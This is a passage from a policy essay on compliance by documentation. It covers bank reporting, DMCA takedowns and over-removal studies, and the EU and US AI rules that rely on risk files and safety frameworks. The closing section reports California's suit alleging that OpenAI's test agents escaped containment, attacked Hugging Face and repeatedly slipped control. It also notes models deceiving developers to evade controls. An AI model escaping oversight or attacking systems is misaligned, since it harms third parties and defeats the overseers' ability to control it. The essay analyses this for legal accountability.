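Of the three tests for whether operators adopted a control as proof, only exposure has much support here. American filings jumped after the 2004 penalties, and Italian banks filed more after supervisors disciplined them. But banks that filed sincerely would have responded in the same way, so the case for defensive filing depends on the other two tests, harm and neglect.

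The harm test requires evidence that money laundering does not fall as reports increase. Nobody can observe how much laundering there is, so researchers use substitutes. Ratings of the reports are the most direct substitute, and in Italy they are evidence against defensive filing. The United States publishes nothing comparable. Convictions are closer to what the public cares about, but they also depend on the police, the prosecutors and the wording of the law. The share of IRS investigations that begin with a filing is probably the best American figure, but it comes from only one agency.

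Banks would pass the neglect test only if they were giving up useful work that leaves no record in order to produce reports. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that a bank might file before it had fully investigated, in order to meet the 30-day deadline. The report would then replace the telephone call that could have cleared the customer or confirmed the suspicion. GAO does not say how often banks do this, and the Bank Policy Institute's figure of $2.4 billion does not separate investigating customers from writing about them. TD Bank did neglect an effective control, but it did so to save money, and the control was automated monitoring, which leaves plenty of records. A researcher with access to a bank's case files could look for neglect by checking whether staff spent less time on each case after a competitor had been fined.

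## Do online services remove lawful material to avoid copyright liability?

Outsiders can check a copyright complaint more easily than a bank's decision to report a customer, which they can seldom judge because the reports are confidential. Anyone can compare a video with the film it supposedly copies. Researchers can also post a plainly lawful text, complain about it under a false name, and see whether the service removes it.

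### From notice to restoration

Suppose that a teacher uploads a video criticising a film, with a few short clips from it, and the studio objects. Section 512 of U.S. Code's *Title 17*, the part of the DMCA that contains the safe harbour Cox lost, lets the studio get the video removed without suing anyone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* divides the procedure into five steps:

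1. The studio sends the video site a signed notice that identifies the film and the video, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The site removes the video "expeditiously".
3. The site promptly tells the teacher.
4. The teacher may send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
5. The site passes the counter-notice to the studio and restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the studio has sued the teacher by then.

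As the U.S. Copyright Office points out, complying with a takedown notice is always voluntary, but a service that complies gains protection from damages.

The teacher may well have acted lawfully. US law allows some unauthorised copying as fair use, for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the original's market. Few people can predict the result with confidence, and the site has to decide quickly.

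The law requires more of a teacher who contests a removal than of the studio that requested it. The studio risks perjury only over its statement that it may act for the copyright owner, while the teacher risks it over the claim that the removal was a mistake. The teacher must also give the studio a name, address and telephone number, and agree to be sued in a federal court. If a search engine removed a link, the teacher normally can't send a counter-notice, because the counter-notice procedure covers only services that store users' material.

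Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay for the resulting damage, including legal fees. But *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that courts have mostly asked what the sender sincerely believed. An appeal court held in 2016 that senders must consider fair use before they complain, but an honest belief is enough, even if it is mistaken. The penalty has occasionally worked, as when the voting-machine company Diebold lost a case in 2004 over notices aimed at embarrassing documents. A teacher whose video earned nothing would have little damage to prove.

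### The price of keeping a doubtful item

A copyright owner who wins in court and registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of any loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier in offering such awards and note that the law gives courts little guidance on where in the range to set them.

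Most statutory damages awards are far below the maximum. *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2022) covers 277 awards from contested cases between 2009 and May 2020. The most common award was $750 per work, and more than half were under $6,000. But nearly a fifth were above $30,000, and the median for wilful infringement was $10,000.

Suppose that the video site expects to earn $5 from the teacher's video. If the site ignores the notice, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the studio will sue. A lawsuit would cost the site $100,000 to defend, and it would have a 30 percent chance of losing and paying the $10,000 median. Apart from the median, these numbers are invented. The expected cost of keeping the video is:

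0.001 × ($100,000 + 0.3 × $10,000) = $103

| | Doubtful video | Video that is certain to win in court |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of keeping it | $103 | $100 |
| Cost of removing it | $5 | $5 |

The site removes the video in both cases, and whether the video is lawful changes the site's calculation by only $3. The site would keep the doubtful video if the chance of a lawsuit were below about 1 in 20,600, and the certainly lawful one if the chance were below 1 in 20,000. In practice, lawfulness matters somewhat more, because a studio with a hopeless case is less likely to sue and a court may make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

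Statutory damages hardly affect this decision about a single video. Even an award of $150,000 would raise the expected cost only from $103 to $145. They matter much more when a lawsuit covers many works. For 1,000 songs, the median award for wilful infringement would total $10 million and the maximum $150 million, which would ruin a small company, so its managers may reasonably refuse to take even a tiny risk.

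The example also suggests why the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling for Cox may not change much for sites that store videos. If the ruling cut the site's chance of losing from 30 percent to 5 percent, keeping the video would still cost $100.50. The site would have reason to keep it only if the ruling also made lawsuits much rarer or cheaper to defend.

The law also protects a service from liability to anyone for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. To keep this protection when it removes material stored for a user, the service must tell the user and honour counter-notices. Many services also limit their liability in their terms of use. Services are therefore in much the same position as the bank in Takáts's model, which could be fined for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily. But unlike an unnecessary report, which leaves the customer's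 money where it was, an unnecessary removal takes away something a user made.

Once the teacher sends a counter-notice, the site has an incentive to restore the video, because it can earn its $5 without becoming liable. The law therefore provides a remedy for excessive removal, but it depends on a user willing to risk a lawsuit from a film studio.

### How services say they decide

Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services said they removed material even when they were unsure about the complaint. Four removed everything that anyone complained about. One said its staff made "six passes" to find material when a notice described its location poorly, because it feared statutory damages. Another, which had a rigorous board to review borderline cases, described each refusal to remove material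 as "betting the company".

These accounts fit the calculation, but they also show that services often resisted the incentive to remove material. Most still had people read the notices, and one large service might have as many as fifteen employees examine a difficult request. Some that depended on a loyal community of users rejected weak complaints or asked the sender to withdraw them. One of these would contact the sender if a video looked like fair use, though it removed the video if the sender insisted. Several services said they took this trouble because users who felt badly treated would go elsewhere. In the example, the site would resist only if losing users cost it at least about $98 per video.

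Some services that check notices by hand have published rejection rates above 50 percent, so they are not removing everything to be safe. But a high rejection rate can also mean that a service receives many absurd complaints, so it does not show how the service treats doubtful ones.

Interviews cannot measure how much lawful material disappears. The services also had a stake in their answers, because they would benefit from weaker penalties for keeping material and stronger ones for false notices. Their answers are more persuasive when unflattering, as with the four services that said they removed everything.

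### How many notices are flawed?

For their second study, Urban and colleagues used Lumen, a public archive to which a few companies send the notices they receive. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from the more than 108 million requests in the notices from May to October 2013. Law students and the researchers examined each one by hand. Almost all the requests concerned Google's web search, and specialised agents working for music, film and pornography companies had sent most of them automatically.

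A third study examined 1,732 requests about Google Image Search, where the senders were mostly individuals and small businesses. One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of them. She usually complained that something written about her was defamatory or threatening, which is not a copyright matter. The Image Search figures in the table exclude her requests.

| Possible defect | All requests (almost all web search) | Image Search, without Miller |
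|---|---|---|
| Did not properly identify the copyrighted work or the target | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Not really about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Sender may not own the copyright | – | 6.1% |
| Work probably out of copyright | – | 1.0% |
| At least one questionable feature | 28.4% | 36.8% |

With Miller included, 70.2 percent of the Image Search requests were questionable.

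In 4.2 percent of the main sample, the target was plainly not the work that the sender named. For example, a notice on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. At that rate, all 108 million requests sent over the six months would include about 4.5 million mismatches, though the margin of error puts the range at 2 million to 7 million.

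Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog criticised the study from the copyright owners' side. Its post, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright*, points out that Google helped pay for the research and that the study mixes clerical errors with abuse. It also argues that the researchers were too generous about fair use, because they flagged remixes, mashups and cover versions, many of which need a licence. The researchers did not claim to settle any fair-use question, and they say neither of their funders influenced the work. But the criticism is partly fair, since newspapers often reported "questionable" as if it meant "wrong".

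Even without counting possible fair use as a problem, at least 21.1 percent of the requests in the main sample are questionable. That falls to at least 5.7 percent if failures to identify the work or the target, another disputed category, are also not counted. The lower figure is a better guide to how many requests were plainly mistaken, and the higher one to how many a person should have reviewed.

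The researchers may have missed other flaws. In 26 percent of the main sample, the target was gone and they could not examine it, so they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the complaints it had rejected from Lumen.

A more basic limitation is that Google received 99.4 percent of the notices in the archive, which did not include YouTube. Urban and colleagues warn against applying the results to other services. A small blogging site may get better notices than Google, or much worse ones. The sample is also from 2013, and the software that sends the notices was developed for several more years after that.

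### Do services act on the flawed ones?

A flawed notice does no harm if the service rejects it, and some do little harm even if the service complies. For example, several agents kept asking Google to remove links to Megaupload after the authorities shut down the file-sharing site in January 2012.

Google's own figures suggest that flawed requests often succeed. Google accepted 97.3 percent of requests in 2011, according to the Nova Southeastern University post. That rate measures how often Google complied, not how many requests were valid, though the post treats it as evidence that few were bad. If Google accepted 97 of every 100 requests and 28 of the 100 were questionable, it must have accepted at least 25 of the questionable ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years, and Google may have removed links to pirated films in response to many of the 25.

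Urban and colleagues report that Google removed 58.8 percent of the links in the Image Search complaints. Miller sent 52.9 percent of the requests, and everyone else sent 47.1 percent. Even if Google had granted every request from everyone else, it would have had to grant more than a fifth of Miller's, or 11.7 percent of the total, to reach 58.8 percent. This calculation treats links and requests as equivalent, which is not quite right, but it still suggests that Google removed a fair number of links over complaints that had nothing to do with copyright. Google also refused to remove about 41 percent of the links.

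### Complaints from people who did not exist

Researchers can run a cleaner test by sending a service a false complaint about lawful material. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, with a notice that the work was in the public domain. The group then used a free Hotmail address to claim the copyright in the name of an invented lawyer for an invented society (Nas, 2004, *ISP Notice & take down*).

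Seven of the ten providers removed the text. The fastest took three hours, and another sent the "lawyer" its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Of the three that left the text up, only XS4ALL had evidently looked at it. UPC doubted that the society existed, and Freeler sent only automatic replies, so the text may have stayed up there because nobody read the complaint.

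Three of the providers, XS4ALL, Planet Internet and Demon, sent the complainant nearly identical questionnaires asking for identification and proof. The group returned them with a false address, the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall and no new evidence. A lawyer at XS4ALL read the answers and rejected the claim, but Planet and Demon gave their customers 48 hours to remove the page. All three providers had a record of asking the right questions, but the questionnaires did not protect the customers of Planet and Demon.

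The test made removal more likely because the invented customer never answered the provider's messages. A real customer might have pointed out that the author had been dead for 117 years. Dutch providers also worked under a European directive that called for quick action but, unlike the American law, gave users no right to have material restored.

EDRi's *Study* (2004) reported that Ahlert and colleagues at Oxford ran a smaller test in 2003 to compare the British and American legal systems. They posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in the nineteenth century, on one British and one American site, then complained on behalf of a made-up John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. According to Nas, the British provider removed the page within 24 hours. The American provider asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers stopped because they would have had to lie in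 a formal legal statement.

The declaration required by the American provider gave the Mill text a little protection, even though nobody there seemed to have looked at the page. Such a requirement can discourage a false complaint even if nobody checks the complaint, at least when the complainant has scruples. Erickson and Kretschmer say in a 2021 evidence review that providers in this test removed the material in nearly all cases, which is hard to reconcile with one removal and one unfinished attempt.

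In a 2011 study in India for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven online services. Six removed more than the law required. The Indian rules covered many kinds of unlawful content, so the result concerns fear of liability in general, not just copyright liability.

The three tests, all run more than a decade ago, covered nineteen services, which the researchers did not choose at random. The results show that services sometimes remove plainly lawful material when a stranger complains, but not how often this happens to real users, who can dispute a complaint and whose cases are usually less clear than Multatuli's.

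Erickson and Kretschmer studied 1,839 music parodies that users uploaded to YouTube in 2012 and found that 40.8 percent were gone four years later. Copyright complaints caused only some of these removals, since users also delete their own videos and close their accounts. Some of the parodies may also have infringed copyright, though the researchers thought many should have qualified for an exception.

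### Why users seldom fight back

Only one of the services and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of complaints. Services thought the wording of the notices frightened people, and that most users knew too little about copyright to judge the risk. A counter-notice is also useless for anything urgent, because the material isn't restored for at least ten business days. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, a few weeks before the election, when YouTube removed several of the campaign's advertisements.

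Copyright owners say counter-notices are rare because most people who receive a notice know that they have infringed. One owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two corrected the owner's administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that did not expect anyone to sue them there. The Nova Southeastern University post adds that uploading a file again is easier than sending a counter-notice. It also objects that the researchers never interviewed a user whose material had been removed, so their account of what users feared came from the services.

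YouTube's figures give some support to both sides. Its Content ID system compares uploads with works that copyright owners have supplied, and lets an owner block a matching video or, more commonly, take its advertising income. In the first half of 2021, the system produced about 722 million claims. Users disputed 3.7 million, or 0.5 percent, and 60 percent of the disputes ended in the user's favour.

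About 2.2 million claims failed in six months, or 0.3 percent of all claims. That would be the true error rate only if every user with a good case had disputed, which is unlikely. Undisputed claims are also unlikely to have been wrong as often as disputed ones, 60 percent of which failed, because people with good cases are more likely to dispute. The true rate lies somewhere between 0.3 and 60 percent, but these figures don't show where. Some users also won because the owner never answered the dispute.

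In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Fiala and Husovec had participants play the roles of providers and creators. According to Erickson and Kretschmer's summary, the providers tended to remove too much and the creators tended not to object. When creators could use an independent body to settle disputes, providers made fewer mistakes and creators earned more.

The example of the teacher's video, which the site saves $98 by removing, helps explain the result. Suppose the site had to pay a charge whenever a user successfully disputed a removal. If only 1 user in 200 did so, which is close to YouTube's dispute rate, the charge would have to be $19,600 to cancel the saving. If half of them did, $196 would be enough. A cheap and safe way to object may therefore do more to protect lawful material than a heavy penalty that few users invoke. But the experiment left out much of what makes real disputes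 frightening, such as a letter from a film studio's lawyers.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

Many of the people who misused copyright notices had a real grievance. In 5.6 percent of the Image Search requests from senders other than Miller, the sender appeared in the photograph but had apparently not taken it. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that such a person usually cannot use the DMCA, even against intimate pictures published without their consent, because the photographer normally owns the copyright.

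The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives people whose intimate images are published without consent a more suitable remedy than copyright law. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' material have had to remove such images, including realistic fakes made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that do not comply.

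The Act gives platforms an even stronger incentive to remove material than the DMCA does. It protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, and it has no counter-notice procedure. A platform that doubts a request has two days to investigate and may be penalized if it wrongly refuses. But a wrong refusal here can do far more harm than leaving up a pirated song, since intimate images can spread within hours and cannot be recalled. A sensible law might therefore accept many more mistaken removals to prevent wrong refusals.

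The number of mistaken removals since May is harder to determine. The Act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive or their responses, and victims have good reason to keep their requests out of a public archive like Lumen. Researchers could count requests and refusals without seeing the images, but only if platforms released the numbers.

### Does removal reduce infringement?

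Excessive removal might be justified if takedowns greatly reduced piracy. Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, and by June 2021 it had received requests to remove more than 5 billion search links, according to Erickson and Kretschmer. Like the number of suspicious activity reports, these figures measure how much people use the system rather than its effect on piracy. They could rise because enforcement works well or because the same files keep coming back.

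Most of the large copyright owners interviewed by Urban and colleagues thought that notices had some success on services that obeyed them. They were much less satisfied with foreign sites that ignored American law. More than two-thirds of the requests in the main sample concerned links to sites for sharing or finding files. Removing a link from Google leaves the file where it was, so the removal may stop a casual searcher but probably not someone who already knows the site.

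Copyright owners' main complaint is that removed files soon reappear. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she spent "countless hours" trying to have her music removed, mostly without success. The Nova Southeastern University post accuses the researchers of neglecting this problem. Reappearing files also help to explain why owners rely on automated notices. Nobody could check a thousand copies of a film by watching each one, so owners use software that can recognise a copy in seconds.

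The post recommends agreements between copyright owners and internet providers, and gives the example of a provider whose notices fell from 1 million a year to about 100,000 after one such agreement. The drop saved the provider a great deal of work. But the film and music groups that signed the agreement had stopped sending DMCA notices to participating providers, so the number would have fallen whether or not customers copied less.

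A proper test of whether takedowns reduce piracy would compare how much people copied, or how much copyright owners sold, on similar services with different removal practices. The studies of notices count complaints and removals but not the copying that continued unnoticed, so their results would look the same whether takedowns had halved piracy or moved it to another site.

Many copyright owners want services to keep removed files from returning, and some large services already use filters to do this. A 2019 European Union copyright directive shifted services' duty from removing infringing material after a complaint towards preventing it from appearing. A filter is more likely than a notice to stop repeated uploads of the same film. But it can also block a teacher's lawful video before anyone has seen it, and small services may not be able to afford a filter that can distinguish such a video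 from an infringing copy.

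## Which AI rules make documents the test of care?

AI developers comply with most of the new AI laws by writing documents that describe a system's risks, the tests they ran and the precautions they took. An online service, by contrast, keeps its copyright safe harbour by removing material, and anyone can check whether it is gone. How much an AI law protects the public depends on what it requires besides the documents.

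A law could require the warehouse whose forklift broke a visitor's leg to have a written procedure for inspecting brakes, and the warehouse could obey it without ever inspecting a brake. If the law also required the warehouse to follow its procedure, someone would have to do the inspections, though the warehouse could write a very easy one. A law could instead require a result, such as every forklift stopping within two metres, and the procedure would then matter only as a way of achieving it. AI rules contain all three duties (to have a document, to follow it and to reach a result), but the duty to have a document is by far the most common.

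### Europe's file for high-risk systems

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, sets its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems. One annex lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Another covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

Suppose that a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, it must manage the software's risks, test it, control the quality of its data and let people oversee it. It must also keep a file that proves all this:

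| What the company writes or stores | Who reads it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management and test results | National authorities, if they ask within ten years |
| Automatic logs of what the software did | The company, its customers, and authorities that ask |
| A quality management system of written policies and procedures | Mainly the company's own staff |
| Instructions that state how accurate the software is | Customers |
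| A signed declaration that the software meets the Act's requirements | Authorities that ask |
| An entry in an EU database | In most cases, the public |

For hiring software and most other sensitive uses, no outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale. The company assesses its own software, signs the declaration and may then sell it throughout the EU. If it neglects these duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Medical devices more often need an outside assessor, because the law on devices already requires one.

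According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a summary for lawyers, a company gains a presumption of conformity if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies. An authority that doubts the software then has to show what is wrong with it. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, following the standards also lets a company assess itself where it would otherwise need an outside body.

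The Act is much less specific about how safe the software has to be. Article 9, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, requires the company to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the software's purpose, but the company defines them itself. One vendor might require its rankings to agree with those of experienced recruiters 70 percent of the time, another 90 percent, and each could pass its own test. The Act also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the accuracy "appropriate", so an authority could reject the 70 percent threshold, but the Act contains no number to support that decision.

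A company can even use a document to take its product off the high-risk list. If its hiring tool only converts CVs into a standard format, the company may conclude that the tool poses no significant risk. It must write down its reasons before it sells the tool and show them to an authority on request.

If an authority finds that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company to deal with the danger, even if the system meets every requirement of the Act. A good file may protect the company from a fine, but it doesn't exempt the product from such an order. The authority has to discover the danger first, though, and the power applies after the product is on sale.

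### When the European duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the first deadline. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The regulation also simplifies the documentation that small and medium-sized firms must produce.

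The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026. They are much closer to a duty to reach a result, because they depend on what the system produces.

Separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026. Developers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. So a regulator reads these documents, unlike most of the files on hiring software, but the developer still proposes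 the standard.

### Defective software

The AI Act does not provide compensation to injured people. Europeans can seek it under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction moved forward by one day. The manufacturer's liability is strict, but the harm must be death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so a job applicant rejected by biased software could not claim lost wages under the directive.

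Suppose an app tells a patient to take too much of a medicine, and she falls ill. She has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect made her ill, which is hard when the evidence is on the company's servers. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

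The court must presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

If the app was defective and her illness is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link too. It must also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proving it excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

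The disclosure rule makes hiding a bad test result much riskier for a company. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, a commentary for lawyers, calls it a powerful incentive to cooperate. But a court can order a company to disclose only what it has. If nobody ever ran the test, the company has withheld nothing, and the patient must rely on one of the other presumptions.

The AI Act helps close this gap by making certain records compulsory. The directive's preamble gives the lack of legally required logging as an example of a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. But the logging duty for high-risk AI starts a year or more after the directive does. Until then, a claimant has to rely on a breach of other safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

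The earlier example of controls A and B shows how much the directive might change an operator's choice of controls. Control A costs $12 and halves a 10 percent risk of a $1,000 accident, while control B is a $10 file that prevents nothing. If victims can prove a defect after 60 percent of accidents, whatever the file contains, the operator expects to pay $60 with neither control, $42 with A, $70 with B and $52 with both, so it buys A.

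But suppose the file is persuasive enough to reduce the victims' success rate from 60 to 20 percent. B alone then costs the operator $30, and the operator ignores safety again. Replacing negligence with liability for defects is therefore not enough if courts judge the product by the manufacturer's documents. They have to examine how the product behaves.

Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which the directive describes as the "objective" state of knowledge. A company's records of its own diligent research can support the defence, but they don't establish it if other researchers already knew about the problem.

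### Frameworks that American developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft, and ensures that its staff follow the framework. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

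The public can read the framework, except for passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets or security. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

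SB 53 requires developers to do more than have a document. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its handling of catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

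This resembles the test Cox failed, which a lenient policy could have passed. A developer could obey SB 53 by setting its danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But journalists, customers and competitors can compare developers' frameworks and embarrass whoever has the weakest, whereas Cox's subscribers and the music publishers could not see the company's unwritten policy.

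SB 53 is not a safe harbour either. A developer that follows its framework avoids the penalties for breaking it, but the law doesn't require a judge in an injury case to treat this as reasonable care. The developer can still offer the framework as evidence of care, and the injured person can offer any departure from it as evidence of carelessness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have required developers to achieve a result, though a vague one. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated follows California's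 approach and omits the prohibition.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had imposed this requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The auditor will read more than the developer chooses to publish, which should make it harder for a developer to keep a framework it doesn't follow.

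### Credit for following somebody else's framework

A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review. They must also be substantially complying with the generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework. Companies can also qualify if they discover the violation in other ways, such as by testing the system or listening to users' complaints. The defence thus rewards companies for looking for problems, which is a better idea than rewarding them for having a policy.

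But the defence probably protects companies from very little. The Texas law mainly prohibits people from building or using AI with intent to do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Few companies intend such harm, and those that do are unlikely to report it honestly in an internal review. Like Cox's safe harbour, this defence is worth only as much as the liability it removes. The file may be more useful earlier, when the attorney general is investigating a complaint and can demand a description of a system's purpose, data and safeguards.

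Colorado came closest to turning documents into proof of care. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Courts would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it met the law's other requirements. For a company using AI for these decisions, those requirements included a risk management policy, regular impact assessments and notices to the people affected. The state could have rebutted the presumption, but it would have had to explain why a company that met these requirements had still failed to take reasonable care.

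Nobody has benefited from that presumption, because legislators replaced the law before it took effect. They first postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 passed a narrower law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions. It drops both the general duty of care and the presumption, so companies lose the defence along with the liability it would have protected them from.

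### Promises to the White House

The main federal commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

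Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled. This order is awkward, but if the standards are issued on time, the auditors can still use them for their first full reviews.

Because the commitments are voluntary, breaking one does not by itself lead to a fine, but it could still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public it has an independent auditor when it doesn't, consumer protection laws apply to that false statement whether or not the original promise was binding.

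### Why so few rules set a standard

Most of these rules leave the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. European vendors choose their test thresholds, and Californian developers decide when a risk becomes catastrophic enough to act on. NIST's general AI risk management framework, which many companies use, expressly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A company can therefore follow it closely and still accept a risk that most people would find alarming.

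An outside auditor who can only confirm criteria the company selected can verify that a developer followed its framework, but has little basis for calling the framework inadequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for auditors to define their own criteria. It describes the standards for how AI companies should work with independent assessors as nascent, and reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments based on confidential information.

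Legislators have reasonable grounds for leaving standards open. A forklift's stopping distance is easy to measure and stays the same for years. Nobody can measure as reliably how likely a new model is to help someone build a weapon, and models change so fast that a test written into law could be useless within a year. A strict but badly chosen standard could also lead developers to focus on passing the test, like teachers paid by test scores. Asking developers to publish their methods lets regulators learn which ones work before making any compulsory.

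This argument justifies starting with documents, but it is a weaker reason to stop there, and the postponements in Europe suggest that moving beyond them is slow. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards in time for the original deadline. The text of a statute can't show whether the documents already make AI systems safer.

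### How a company's own statements become evidence

In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two older and broader laws on its title page as the basis for the suit, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The complaint contains one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

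California's simplest argument from OpenAI's public statements is that they were misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with monitoring and secure test environments. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. If that is true, the assurances meant to show OpenAI's care are themselves part of the violation.

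OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which also helps the state, because the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. An internal policy can be used against a company that ignores it, as Cox's was. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

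The state had to press for such information. It served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has cooperated (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's description of its safeguards was false.

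The Hugging Face attack also shows how a developer could reasonably argue that SB 53 does not require it to report a serious escape. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the attack injured anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

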